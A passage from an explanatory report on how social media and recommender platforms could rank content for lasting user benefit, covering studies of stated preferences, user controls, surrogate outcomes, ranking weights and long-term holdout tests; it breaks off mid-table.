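Everyone also had to read the recommended article, including those who had chosen not to. This avoids a misleading comparison between self-selected groups, and the main results did not depend on whether people had wanted to read the article. In a real feed, however, people don't benefit from articles they don't read. In a rough calculation where a rating of 1 counts as no benefit and only those who chose the article benefit from it, the "actual" recommendation brings 0.52 × 2.20 = 1.14 points of feeling better off per person, and the "ideal" one brings 0.40 × 2.91 = 1.16. The "ideal" recommendation loses almost all of its advantage because fewer people choose to read the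 article. An operator who wants to serve ideal preferences therefore also has to make the items that match them appealing.

A study of one article read in one session can't show whether the benefit lasts. Participants reported whether they felt better off just after reading, which is still a short-term measure. Khambatta and colleagues did not test what participants had learned about personal finance or whether anyone saved more money afterwards. They asked participants to predict whether they would use the service again, but did not observe whether they did. Someone who welcomes one article on pensions may also be tired of the subject by the tenth.

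### What Twitter users said they wanted

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that the platform's algorithm would have shown each user and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

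Users rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the latest tweets, and rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24).

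The researchers then built a third feed for each user. They gave a tweet 1 point if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more like it, and kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets. The tweets in this feed expressed more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than those in the algorithm's feed.

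Closer analysis showed that the feed was less hostile almost entirely because it removed tweets by the other side, especially those attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. An operator who wants citizens to encounter opposing views would consider this only a partial success.

Breaking ties between tweets differently may be a fairly simple remedy. Many tweets tie on a three-point scale, and Milli and colleagues had broken these ties at random. When they instead favoured tweets without partisan hostility, hostile content fell greatly and users did not see more from their own side than before. A platform could also choose from thousands of posts, including civil ones by political opponents, which may have been rare among the study's twenty tweets.

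The result probably overstates how well a platform could satisfy these preferences, because the researchers ranked tweets by people's real answers, while a platform would mostly have to rely on weak predictions of those answers. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study provides little evidence about informative content, because it measured emotion and partisanship but not whether people learned anything from the tweets.

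### Do people give flattering answers?

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do more than what they say. Users who tell a researcher that they want more documentaries may just want to look good to the researcher or to themselves. A recommender based on such answers would recommend content that users say they want but then skip.

This bias affects a ranking only if it is stronger for some items than for others. If users add a point to every answer, the order stays the same, but if they add a point for documentaries and not for comedies, documentaries rise in the ranking even though users don't value them more highly. Unfortunately, operators need to compare these two kinds of item.

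The experiments suggest that people are at least partly candid about what they value. Khambatta and colleagues' participants admitted to enjoying the tempting articles more. In the Twitter study, people asked for less from their political opponents but were content to keep seeing insults aimed at those opponents, which they would be unlikely to say if they were trying to appear broad-minded. The phone users who paid for time limits were acting on their stated wishes. Still, some people may have said finance tips had made them better off because they felt that the tips ought to.

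When asked what they value, users may praise documentaries they don't want to watch. An old way around this problem is to ask whether *other people* would find a post annoying, but that measures what users believe about others rather than what they value themselves. An operator could instead tell users that a high rating will bring them more of the same, which gives them a reason not to overstate their interest. The operator could also ask again a week later, when users have seen what their first answers led to.

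Operators can use stated preferences alongside engagement, and Milli and colleagues expect a combination of the two. For example, an operator can use clicks to find out which documentaries a user is likely to watch and surveys to find out whether the user wants documentaries at all.

### Questions about the whole service

Surveys can identify problems that are hard to see in any single item. YouTube has asked visitors questions such as whether their homepage that day had too many clickbait videos or too few videos on new topics. Meta has regularly surveyed Facebook and Instagram users about whether they have experienced problems such as bullying or misinformation in the past seven days. Such surveys can reveal harassment that automatic classifiers miss, because whether a message is harassment may depend on the relationship between the sender and the recipient.

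Broader survey questions have been a disappointing guide to ranking. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. The change raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5%, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between people who had the change and a group that had gone six months without it. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes usually move measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations within one to six months.

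An operator needs about 6,300 survey answers in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, by a standard calculation. For an effect of 0.01, it needs about 157,000. A small average effect can also hide a large effect on some users, since an average change of 1% may be a change of 10% for a tenth of users and no change for the rest. If satisfaction falls, the operator cannot tell from a survey about the whole service which of last month's thousands of posts were responsible.

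One workshop participant advised that "a narrow scope works". Platforms have managed to reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, for example, but can do little to raise teenagers' general well-being. An operator interested in informative content would probably learn more by asking users whether anything in last week's feed helped them do or decide something than by asking how satisfied they are with their lives.

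### Follows, saves and replies

Users also show what they want through deliberate actions. Following accounts is the most useful of these for an operator because it is more widespread than the use of other controls, which only a few percent of users touch. Workshop participants found that actions showing clear intent, such as following an account, bookmarking a post or registering for an event, tend to matter more for retention than quick reactions.

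Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that the accounts people followed on X matched their values much better than the posts the algorithm promoted (*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, 2026). They recruited 715 American users of X in the autumn of 2024 and asked them how important each of 19 basic human values was to them. The values came from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and include pleasure, achievement, caring and tradition. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts.

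The researchers compared the two orderings on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). Posts from followed accounts averaged 0.30. The values the algorithm tended to promote from among those posts scored −0.15, so it mildly favoured values that people cared less about. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

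Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are part of the reason. People's likes and reposts fitted their values fairly well, but their replies hardly did, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values. People often reply to disagree. X weights a predicted reply much more heavily than a predicted like, so users who argue with a post may see more posts they disagree with. The evidence is thin, because the analysis of individual behaviour covers only 961 actions by 149 people, and only 6.8% of those actions were replies. These results also don't show that people want to read only what fits their values. A person who cares little about tradition may still want to know what traditionalists think.

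Following an account is also an imprecise way for users to say what they want, since it covers the account's lectures and its holiday photos alike. Milli and colleagues point out that recommendations influence whom people follow, so even a feed limited to followed accounts partly reflects earlier recommendations.

A save gives information about a specific item, and because the user is choosing for later, present bias should affect it less. Khambatta and colleagues used this in their models, which combined ratings of how likely people were to save an article with ratings of how likely they were to read it immediately. Saves have the same weakness as the DVD queues, since users may leave the worthier items unopened.

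### Settings that few people use

Platforms have offered direct controls for years. Meta's *User Control* lists buttons marked "Interested" and "Not interested", an X that hides a post and reduces similar ones, and a filter for unwanted words. On most of the platforms in the workshop, only a few percent of users used any control other than following.

Users who leave a setting alone aren't necessarily content with it. An internal Meta document from 2021, released in a court case, describes a setting that hides the number of likes. When users had to switch it on, 0.72% did so. When it was on by default, 35% left it on and 65% switched it off. Many people will evidently change a setting that bothers them, but about a third seem to accept either default, so an operator can't infer their preferences from the setting. One platform found that it could raise participation as much as tenfold. Platforms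 have tried prompting people and putting the control on each item, among other methods.

Even controls that people rarely use can be useful. In 2022 Facebook trained a model to predict when people would dislike a post, based partly on who had clicked the X. Using the model in the ranking raised the "worth your time" survey measure by 3.3% and a measure of whether posts help people understand political issues by 3.9%. But some users report or hide posts to harm an opponent, so platforms limit how much one person's signals count.

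### The cost of steering by behaviour

Users who ignore the settings can still try to train the recommender by skipping what they don't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates what this requires of them. Its example is a user who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging and distracting. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users decide whether to start, but impulse determines when they stop. A recommender that maximizes listening time will keep playing the singer's songs.

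Let $r_b$ be the benefit of a calm item and $r_a$ the smaller benefit of a distracting one. A user who accepts whatever comes gets $r_a$ every time. A user who refuses the singer gets nothing at first and then $r_b$ every time, because in the model a single refusal reveals what kind of user this is. If the user values each future item at γ times the one before it, refusing is worthwhile when

$$\frac{\gamma\, r_b}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_a}{1-\gamma}, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_b}{r_b-r_a}$$

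The user plans roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ items ahead. For steering to be worthwhile, the user has to plan more than 5 items ahead if $r_b = 5$ and $r_a = 4$, and more than 10 if $r_a = 4.5$. Steering is therefore least attractive when the tempting content is nearly as good as the alternative, but little is at stake then. The planning requirement applies when most other listeners prefer the singer, which makes it hard to change the recommender's default by skipping only occasionally.

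A "not interested" button can help. Suppose pressing it takes effort $c = 0.5$, and the distracting songs hold people's attention twice as long as calm ones. In Shirali's model, the user can then press the button and still listen to the singer about half the time it comes up, so they can send the message without giving up the whole benefit. The necessary horizon falls from 5 items to 3.5 in the first case and from 10 to 6.5 in the second.

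Real users probably face a heavier burden than this, because Shirali assumes that users know exactly how much each item benefits them and that the algorithm correctly interprets every refusal. Present-biased users are also the least likely to plan ten items ahead, so they need the button most.

### Choosing between algorithms

An operator could also offer several algorithms and let users pick one, a proposal that appeals to people who don't trust platforms to choose well. This works only if users can tell which algorithm is better for them. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested this in a laboratory by having people choose from lists of lotteries that paid $0, $5 or $10. With lotteries, a researcher can measure someone's attitude to risk and then calculate what each list is worth to that person.

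One algorithm ranked the lotteries by their value to the participant. The other also considered their cost to the "platform". For example, a cautious person might find a certain $5 as good as a 60% chance of $10. The first algorithm would rank them equally, and the second would rank the certain $5 higher because it costs the platform a dollar less on average. After ten rounds with each algorithm, participants could pay to raise their chance of getting the one they preferred for the last ten rounds.

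On average, participants were willing to pay for the better algorithm, and the biased one led them to choose lotteries with lower average payouts. But the amount they would pay had little relation to how much they stood to gain. People may therefore be willing to pay for a recommender without being good at judging its value, which casts some doubt on the higher price that Khambatta and colleagues' participants said they would pay for "ideal" recommendations. The value of a news feed should be even harder to judge, because part of the benefit may come years later.

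### Feeds that follow written instructions

In 2026 several large platforms began to let people describe what they want in their own words. *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (Meta, 2026) announced that Threads users in four countries could write a public post beginning with "Dear Algo" to say what they would like to see more or less of. Instagram's main feed gained a tool for choosing topics in June (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). Facebook followed in October with a chatbot prompt for adding or removing interests (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). YouTube has introduced a "Custom Feed" that responds to written prompts, according to *अपनी भाषा में लिखकर तैयार करें मनपसंद फीड* (2026) in the Indian newspaper Jagran.

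These tools became possible because language models can put a recommender's categories into words. Instagram explains that its system had long stored a photo of an actor's outfit close to a video by the actor's stylist, but only as coordinates. A language model can label such a cluster "men's fashion", and the user can then accept or delete the label.

The new controls have limits that make them less useful for seeking lasting benefits. A "Dear Algo" request works for three days, so it suits following a basketball game better than learning Spanish. Requests are also public, which may discourage people from mentioning a health problem or a debt. Instagram users can't ask for more posts from the accounts they follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*), which is unfortunate if followed accounts fit people's values as well on Instagram as they did on X.

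*CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows how a written request can become part of an ordinary ranking score. During training, a language model judges whether someone who had made a given request would approve of a given item, and a smaller, faster model then learns to imitate these judgments. When a real user types a request, the system processes the text once, predicts approval for every candidate item, and adds each prediction to that item's usual weighted sum.

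The operator still has to choose how much weight the user's request gets, and if the weight is too low, a platform can offer a control that accepts any request but barely changes the ranking. In the earlier example with X's weights, the comic clip scored 0.157 and the explanation of mortgage interest 0.125. Suppose the user asks for help with money, and the predicted approval is 0.8 for the explanation and 0.1 for the clip. With a weight of 0.04 on the request, the clip still scores higher, at 0.161 to 0.157. With a weight of 0.05, the explanation scores higher, at 0.165 to 0.162.

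In a study with 19 users of the film website Letterboxd, CTRL-Rec increased people's sense of control and their satisfaction without reducing engagement, although a study this small could easily miss a moderate drop. In *SteerEval*, Zhou and Joachims (2026) consider it unclear whether current recommenders based on written profiles follow such commands, and they developed a test for this that pays particular attention to niche topics. Workshop participants hoped that written controls would attract people whose wishes don't fit a menu, but they doubted that users who won't press a button would write full sentences.

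People who can't name the topics they want to see may still know what they value. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) let people set weights for Schwartz's 19 values. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each value, and the software scores the post by multiplying these ratings by the user's weights. Pleasure is one of the values, so users can explicitly ask for entertainment by giving it a high weight.

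In two experiments with 141 and 250 people, participants saw their own X feed in its usual order and reordered by their values, without labels, and tried to identify the reordered version. They could do so, but their accuracy fell as they combined more values, then levelled off. Across 188 feeds, the two versions placed a pair of posts in the same order only about 53% of the time, barely more than chance. However, recognizing a feed that expresses caring or independent thought does not necessarily mean benefiting from it. An operator who wants to promote informative content would also need labels for what a reader could learn from each post.

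## Putting slow benefits into the ranking score

Labels for what a reader could learn from a post would still not show whether the reader benefits later. An operator who waited a year to find out would be training the ranking model on last year's posts. Operators therefore use a proxy outcome that they can measure soon to predict one that appears much later. Statisticians call this proxy a surrogate. Medical researchers used the idea first, because clinical trials can take years to show whether a treatment works.

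To build a proxy, an operator fits a model that predicts late outcomes from early behaviour, using past users for whom both are recorded. The model then estimates late outcomes for today's users before those outcomes can be observed. Researchers call this estimate a surrogate index, especially when it combines several early measurements. The ranking model can learn to predict the index, or the early behaviour behind it, for each item.

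### When a proxy outcome is valid

Suppose a platform wants to know how a change to its ranking will affect use in six months, and its proxy is the number of clicks. The proxy is valid if the change affects later use only through clicks. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) credits this condition to a 1989 paper by Prentice and writes it as

$$A \perp\!\!\!\perp Y \mid S, X$$

where $A$ is the change, $Y$ the late outcome, $S$ the proxy and $X$ what the platform already knew about the user. In words, if two users have the same history and the same number of clicks, knowing which of them received the change should not help anyone predict their later use.

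Clickbait breaks this condition. Suppose past records show that people who click on one more item a day use the platform on 0.5 more days in the sixth month. A change that promotes misleading headlines adds two clicks a day, so the proxy predicts a gain of 2 × 0.5 = 1 day. But readers who keep opening disappointing articles also come to distrust the feed. Suppose this distrust reduces use by 1.5 days. The true effect is then a loss of half a day, which the proxy misses because early clicks don't reflect the distrust. Statisticians call it a surrogate paradox when a proxy gets the direction of the late effect wrong. Facebook saw this pattern when it stopped demoting clickbait for a group of users. They were more active after a month but less active after two years.

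Clicks can be misleading even when readers aren't disappointed by what they open. People with more free time click more today and will also use the platform more in six months. If each extra daily click predicts 0.5 more days of use but causes only 0.1, two extra clicks a day add 0.2 days, not one. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) therefore splits the condition into two requirements. The change must affect the late outcome only through the early measurements, and no unobserved factor may influence both those measurements and the late outcome. An index that also counts how often readers leave an article within seconds would capture some of the disappointment, but free time would still distort it.

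*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most of them did not consider reversals a widespread problem, but the workshop identified three kinds of change where reversals are more likely: pricing, aggressive monetization in games, and changes to content quality. Promoting informative content changes content quality, so the experts' general view may not apply to it.

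*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of Netflix data with results after 63 days. The two led to the same conclusion about 95% of the time, but agreement is easier when many changes have no detectable effect. Of the changes worth launching according to the 63-day results, the predictions identified only 79% in one comparison and 65% in another.

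These predictions used early observations of the same outcome Netflix wanted to predict. According to Sigerson and colleagues, more elaborate indices often do no better and are harder to explain to decision-makers. Early observations of the outcome are not always enough, though. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), decisions based directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably improve on existing practice. But after the first month, a surrogate index gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months.

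### Training on return visits

*Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google team's procedure for finding proxies and training a recommender on them. The team defined a better long-term experience as visiting more often. They started with 2 million people who rarely used a platform that serves billions. Five months later, only 2.3% had become frequent visitors, so the outcome was too rare and too slow to train on directly.

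The researchers then looked for behaviour in the first four weeks that distinguished the future regulars. They measured how widely people's consumption was spread across topics, how often they repeated or finished items, and how soon they returned to various pages. Given a random future regular and a random other user, a model using these measurements identified the future regular 69% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Among users who had started out similarly active, the figure was 57% to 63%. The most consistent signs of a future regular were consuming a wider spread of topics and returning to the homepage sooner.

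They put both signals into a recommender based on reinforcement learning, a method that trains software to choose actions with the highest total reward over time. To encourage a wider spread of topics, they multiplied an item's usual reward by

$$\exp\left[\,5\,(D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}})\right]$$

if the user consumed it. $D$ is the entropy of the topics the user consumed over two weeks, which is 0 if everything was on one topic and rises as consumption spreads out. Take a user whose last ten items were all comedy, and suppose each item has one topic. An eleventh comedy leaves $D$ at 0 and the reward unchanged. A first science video raises $D$ to 0.30 and multiplies the reward by about 4.6. A first celebrity gossip video gets exactly the same bonus.

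For the homepage signal, the Google team multiplied the reward by 11 if the user soon returned to the homepage and properly consumed something there. Both changes increased visiting in live experiments, and the homepage reward worked mainly on people who had rarely visited. The diversity reward also improved a measure of overall enjoyment, and its effects grew during the experiment. But the team used another proxy to judge long-term visiting in that experiment and didn't measure what users had gained from their visits.

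Other companies trained on retention more directly. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, did this with reinforcement learning, and reports lasting gains in retention and daily users.

For *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), Meta asked users right after a video recommendation how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. It collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries, and asked separate samples of users whether a video was worth their time or matched their interests.

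A model based on behaviour alone correctly predicted whether a user would return the next day in 78% of cases. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%, while the "worth your time" answer added nothing. "Worth your time" may still be a good question, since a bicycle repair video can be well worth someone's time without giving them a reason to return.

Users' average answers about returning matched their "worth your time" answers more closely for videos about learning and do-it-yourself (a correlation of 0.69) than for subjects such as celebrities and fashion (0.51). The wish to return is therefore a better sign for educational videos that people valued what they saw, at least right afterwards.

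In a 14-day experiment, Meta used predicted answers in its ranking, and sessions per user rose by 0.03%, or about one extra session for every 3,300. "Not interested" feedback fell by 2.6% and reported content by 1.36%. The improvement in what people saw was clearer than the gain in retention. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish longer-run value to users, although the paper's subtitle refers to "long-term user value".

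The most detailed recent example comes from Pinterest, where people collect images of things such as recipes, clothes and furniture. When a user taps an image, Pinterest shows a larger version along with related images. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them then used Pinterest on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers looked for behaviour that preceded this change.

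Clicks and light contact with many topics looked like good signs when the researchers compared people's activity with their own past totals, but like bad signs when they counted activity per image seen, probably because these signals mostly reflected broad but shallow browsing. Saving images, exploring related images and engaging deeply with several topics were good signs by both measures. The diversity that Google rewarded may therefore be useful only when people do more than glance at each topic.

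Pinterest turned these findings into three "downstream rewards", which credit a recommendation for what happens after it:

- **Deeper sessions.** An image earns credit when the user later saves, downloads or screenshots other images in the same session, with less credit for later steps. If credit shrinks by 10% per step, saving the second and fourth images afterwards earns 0.9 + 0.73 = 1.63.
- **Shallow taps.** An image loses credit if the user opens it for less than a second and then does nothing more with what they find. For less active users, the limit is half a second.
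- **New uses.** A training example counts double if the user engages with an image unlike any of their established interests.

In tests lasting three to four weeks, the first reward raised the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36% and weekly users by 0.1%. The penalty for shallow taps raised the number of such sessions by 0.16%, and the reward for new uses raised it by 0.1%. An earlier version of the penalty used a one-second limit for everyone. It improved the averages, but longer measurement showed that retention was declining among less active users, so Pinterest introduced the separate limit.

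Saving a recipe suggests that someone means to cook it, so it is better evidence of benefit than a click. But Pinterest's target is still return visits. The Pinterest team argue that deeper actions lead to longer sessions, which lead to quicker returns, though they note that their evidence is observational. The paper calls a chain of related images a "rabbit hole", and content that is hard to stop viewing also makes sessions longer.

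*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes another Pinterest project, a ranking system that learns which images people save and later come back to. These return visits are a closer measure of lasting benefit, since someone who reopens a recipe after two weeks is probably using it, though they may just be browsing their collection. The system raised the number of active users by 0.1%, according to the paper's abstract.

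All of these methods look for behaviour that correlates with a later outcome, but encouraging that behaviour need not improve the outcome. *DCEO* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tries to address this at the online shop Taobao, where it defines "long-term value" as money spent in the shop. One model estimates how much a user's later purchases would rise if a combination of early signals rose by a given percentage, and another adjusts the combination to maximise that estimate. In a 41-day test, sales were 0.36% higher than with the usual proxy. The estimates still come from ordinary records, so unobserved differences between users could distort them.

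Platforms have good data on visits and purchases because they record them anyway. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* treats engagement and the diversity of viewing at Netflix as proxies for value to the company, but avoids precise claims about value to users. For informative content, an operator would first have to measure the long-term outcome, for example by quizzing a few thousand randomly chosen users six months after they saw a set of explainers. It could then check whether a one-week quiz score, or a return to a saved item, predicts the six-month score. Surveys can also ask whether a news recommender helps people understand topics, as *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building A News Recommender* (2025) suggests. Its authors know of little or no published research that follows the experience of recommender users over time.

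### Choosing the weight

Suppose an operator has done this work and can predict lasting value. A comedy clip scores 0.6 on predicted watching and 0.2 on predicted lasting value, and an explainer scores 0.4 and 0.5. If watching has a weight of 1 and lasting value a weight of $w$, the ranking scores are

$$\text{comedy} = 0.6 + 0.2w, \qquad \text{explainer} = 0.4 + 0.5w$$

The explainer scores 0.2 less than the comedy when $w$ is 0, but each unit of $w$ adds 0.3 more to its score than to the comedy's, so it ranks first once $w$ exceeds 2/3. An operator who sets $w$ at 1 is deciding that a unit of lasting value is worth as much as a unit of watching.

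Weak predictions stay close to the average, so they hide much of the explainer's advantage. Suppose the average lasting value is 0.35 and the two items' actual values are 0.2 and 0.5. If predictions correlate with actual values at ρ and are right on average, they typically move only ρ² of the way from the average towards the actual value. The predicted gap between the two items shrinks from 0.3 to 0.3ρ², and the weight needed to put the explainer first rises to 2/(3ρ²).

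| Correlation ρ | Predicted lasting value: comedy | Predicted lasting value: explainer | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.277 | 0.424 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.313 | 0.388 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.344 | 0.356 | 16.7 |

The last row uses the correlation that one platform reported for its survey predictions. If an operator raised the weight to 17, an error of 0.02 in predicted lasting value would change the score by 0.34, more than the difference in watching between the two items. The feed would then mostly reflect the model's mistakes. It makes more sense to keep the weight at what lasting value is worth and improve the predictions.

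Another option is to act only on confident predictions, as Meta did with its survey about returning. Meta raised an item's score if the predicted probability of a favourable answer was above 0.76, lowered it if the probability was below 0.38, and otherwise left it unchanged.

Some models make a different mistake, with predictions that scatter widely around the right value instead of staying near the average. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, worked out the best weights for this case. They call a behaviour value-faithful if people do it much more with items they value on reflection than with other items. If the prediction errors for different behaviours are independent, the best weight for behaviour $j$ is proportional to

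$$\frac{\text{value-faithfulness}_j}{\text{variance of the prediction error}_j}$$

If saves reflect value three times as faithfully as likes do, but the errors in predicting saves have nine times the variance, then saves should get a third of the weight of likes.

The researchers tested the formula on links shared on Facebook in 2017, measuring value by "love" reactions. Weights that allowed for prediction errors delivered more value than either weights based on faithfulness alone or Facebook's own weights, which counted each emoji reaction as five likes. The highest-ranked links also contained less misinformation and came from better sources, although the formula targeted neither. But a "love" reaction is a quick response, so the test doesn't show that the weights would favour lasting benefits.

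### Minimum shares, separate feeds and timing

Some platforms already reward informative content through the ranking score. Cunningham and colleagues report that LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice" and uses the prediction in its ranking. Platforms can also remove weights that work against such content. In 2021 Facebook stopped counting predicted comments and shares in the ranking scores of political posts.

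Adding a bonus to the score of informative items mostly changes the feeds of people who were already almost interested enough to be shown them. Suppose the last two places in a feed of ten go to comedies that score 0.50 for each of two users. The two best explainers score 0.45 for Ana and 0.20 for Ben. A bonus of 0.1 for explainers raises their scores to 0.55 for Ana, so both enter her feed, but only to 0.30 for Ben, so his feed stays the same. If Prior is right that wider choice leaves people who avoid news less informed, the people with the most to gain from the bonus are unlikely to see the items it promotes.

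A minimum share of informative items would reach them. If the operator reserves two of the ten places for informative items, Ana and Ben both get two explainers. This lowers the platform's score for Ana's list by 0.10 and for Ben's by 0.60, so a minimum share is in effect a larger bonus for less interested users. It is useful when predictions of each item's lasting value are weak, because it requires only a reliable label for informative items. But the operator has to fill the places even when nothing good is available, and Ben may scroll past both explainers. A sensible rule would also set a minimum quality and leave the places to comedy when no explainer meets it.

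The operator could also put informative content in a separate feed with its own objective. People who open it have decided to learn something, so nobody gives up entertainment they wanted. The operator could rank that feed by predicted quiz results without worrying about watch time. But the feed would probably attract people who already like such content, and tired users would rarely open it late at night. A separate feed is better suited to helping people follow their own plans than to informing the public.

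Choosing the right moment can reduce the conflict between enjoyment and learning. Suppose the explainer's predicted watching score of 0.4 is an average of 0.55 on the morning train and 0.25 late at night, while the comedy scores 0.6 at both times. If predictions of lasting value are accurate, the weight on lasting value needs to be only 0.17 for the explainer to rank first in the morning, compared with 1.17 at night. At a weight of 0.5, the explainer ranks first in the morning and the comedy ranks first at night. Showing people information shortly before they need it, such as voting instructions in the week of an election, also helps because they have less time to forget it. But the operator then has to know or guess what is going on in the user's life, which some users will find intrusive.

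### Facebook's demotion of posts "bad for the world"

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) uses internal documents to describe a ranking change that Facebook tested in 2020, which was intended to benefit more than the individual user. Facebook had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and widely seen posts were more likely to be rated bad. It then trained a model to predict which posts users would rate bad and ranked those posts lower.

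The first version reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but people also opened Facebook less often. According to an internal summary, the results were good apart from the decrease in sessions, which "motivated us to try a different approach". The team then demoted more posts, but less strongly. This version left more objectionable content in people's feeds than the first but did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

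A Facebook spokesman told the reporters that the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent. Still, the number of sessions clearly influenced how strong the demotion could be. Pinterest has a similar constraint, since it chooses weights that improve retention while holding immediate engagement steady. Under such a rule, a slow benefit can affect the ranking only to the extent that engagement doesn't fall. An explainer that is worth more than a comedy but holds people's attention for less time may never move up in the ranking.

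Sessions may have fallen early on because people missed posts they enjoyed, or because they found it easier to stop checking the app. The clickbait example suggests that some losses of this kind reverse after months. Even a permanent loss would not settle whether the stronger demotion was worthwhile, because sessions do not measure benefits to other people. Users' opinions about what is bad for the world concern those benefits, but don't measure them either.

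After the American election that November, Facebook also temporarily gave more weight to news publishers' quality scores, which normally played a minor role. This made large mainstream outlets more visible and highly partisan pages less so. Some employees asked to keep what they called the "nicer news feed", but an executive said the company had never planned to make the changes permanent.

### How creators respond

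Creators study what a feed rewards and adapt to it. Facebook found in 2019 that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, were running many of the most popular American pages for particular ethnic and religious groups. They mainly reposted content that had already drawn high engagement. According to leaked documents cited by Milli, Pierson and Garg, political parties in Europe felt that a change to Facebook's algorithm had forced them to make their posts more negative.

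Creators could easily imitate informative content. If a classifier learns that good explanatory videos have charts, a calm narrator and a title starting with "How", creators can add all three to a video that teaches nothing. If saves add a lot to the ranking score, creators can end every clip by asking viewers to save it. Saves then stop being a valid proxy for later benefits, because the operator established that link when people mostly saved things they meant to use.

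In the model by Milli, Pierson and Garg, two creators compete for the top place, and each can put effort into faking the behaviours that count towards the ranking. The relative effort they put into faking each behaviour is proportional to its weight divided by the difficulty of faking it. If saves and returns to saved items have the same weight, but returns are four times as hard to fake, creators put four times as much effort into faking saves as returns. Both creators make the same effort, so it is wasted because the ranking doesn't change. An operator who cares about creators should therefore give more weight to behaviour that is hard to fake.

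The researchers point out that this conclusion changes if the effort improves the content. A creator who wants viewers to pass a quiz a week later may have to explain things better. Teaching to the quiz would be welcome if the questions covered what people need to know and changed often enough that creators couldn't simply read out the answers. Quiz results are also harder to fake than a calm narrator, although a creator could still organize people to answer correctly.

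Ranking can also affect how many explainers get made. A well-researched explainer may take a week to make and a comic clip an hour, so a creator who gets the same number of views for both will probably make clips. Lada and colleagues (2022) account for this in *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling*. They use an experiment and machine learning to estimate which creators would produce the most long-run value for users if the platform showed their work to more of the people who already enjoy it.

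How creators respond could matter more to an operator than the order of today's feed. A modest bonus might change only a few places in each user's feed and still bring a good science channel enough extra views to keep going. An ordinary launch test would not detect this effect, because it assigns users, not creators, to the old and new rankings, and both groups choose from the same supply of videos.

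## Testing a change over months and years

To find out what a ranking change does over a year, a platform has to keep a random group of users on the old ranking for that long, which is called a holdout experiment. Because the group is random, any later differences between it and the other users should come only from the change or from chance. Twitter, for example, kept about 1% of its users on a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, after it introduced a ranked one in 2016.

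Holdouts require engineers to maintain two systems and leave the holdout group without any improvements. They are also rare compared with short tests. According to Sigerson and colleagues, platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, but only about seven platforms are known to have tested a single feature for three months or longer.

### Why two weeks can give the wrong sign

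People take time to change their habits. Experts at the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues said that when a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If half of the remaining effect appears each month, a two-week test captures only 29% of the final effect and a three-month test captures 88%.

A test that captures 29% of an effect still gets its direction right. The direction can be wrong if a change has a fast effect and a slower one that works against it. Suppose a platform stops demoting misleading headlines. Activity rises by 0.4% at once because people click more, but they gradually lose trust in the feed, which eventually reduces activity by 1%. If half of this loss appears every six months, the total effect after $t$ months, in per cent, is

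$$0.4 - 1.0 \times \left(1 - 2^{-t/6}\right)$$

| Time since the change | Effect on activity |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | +0.34% |
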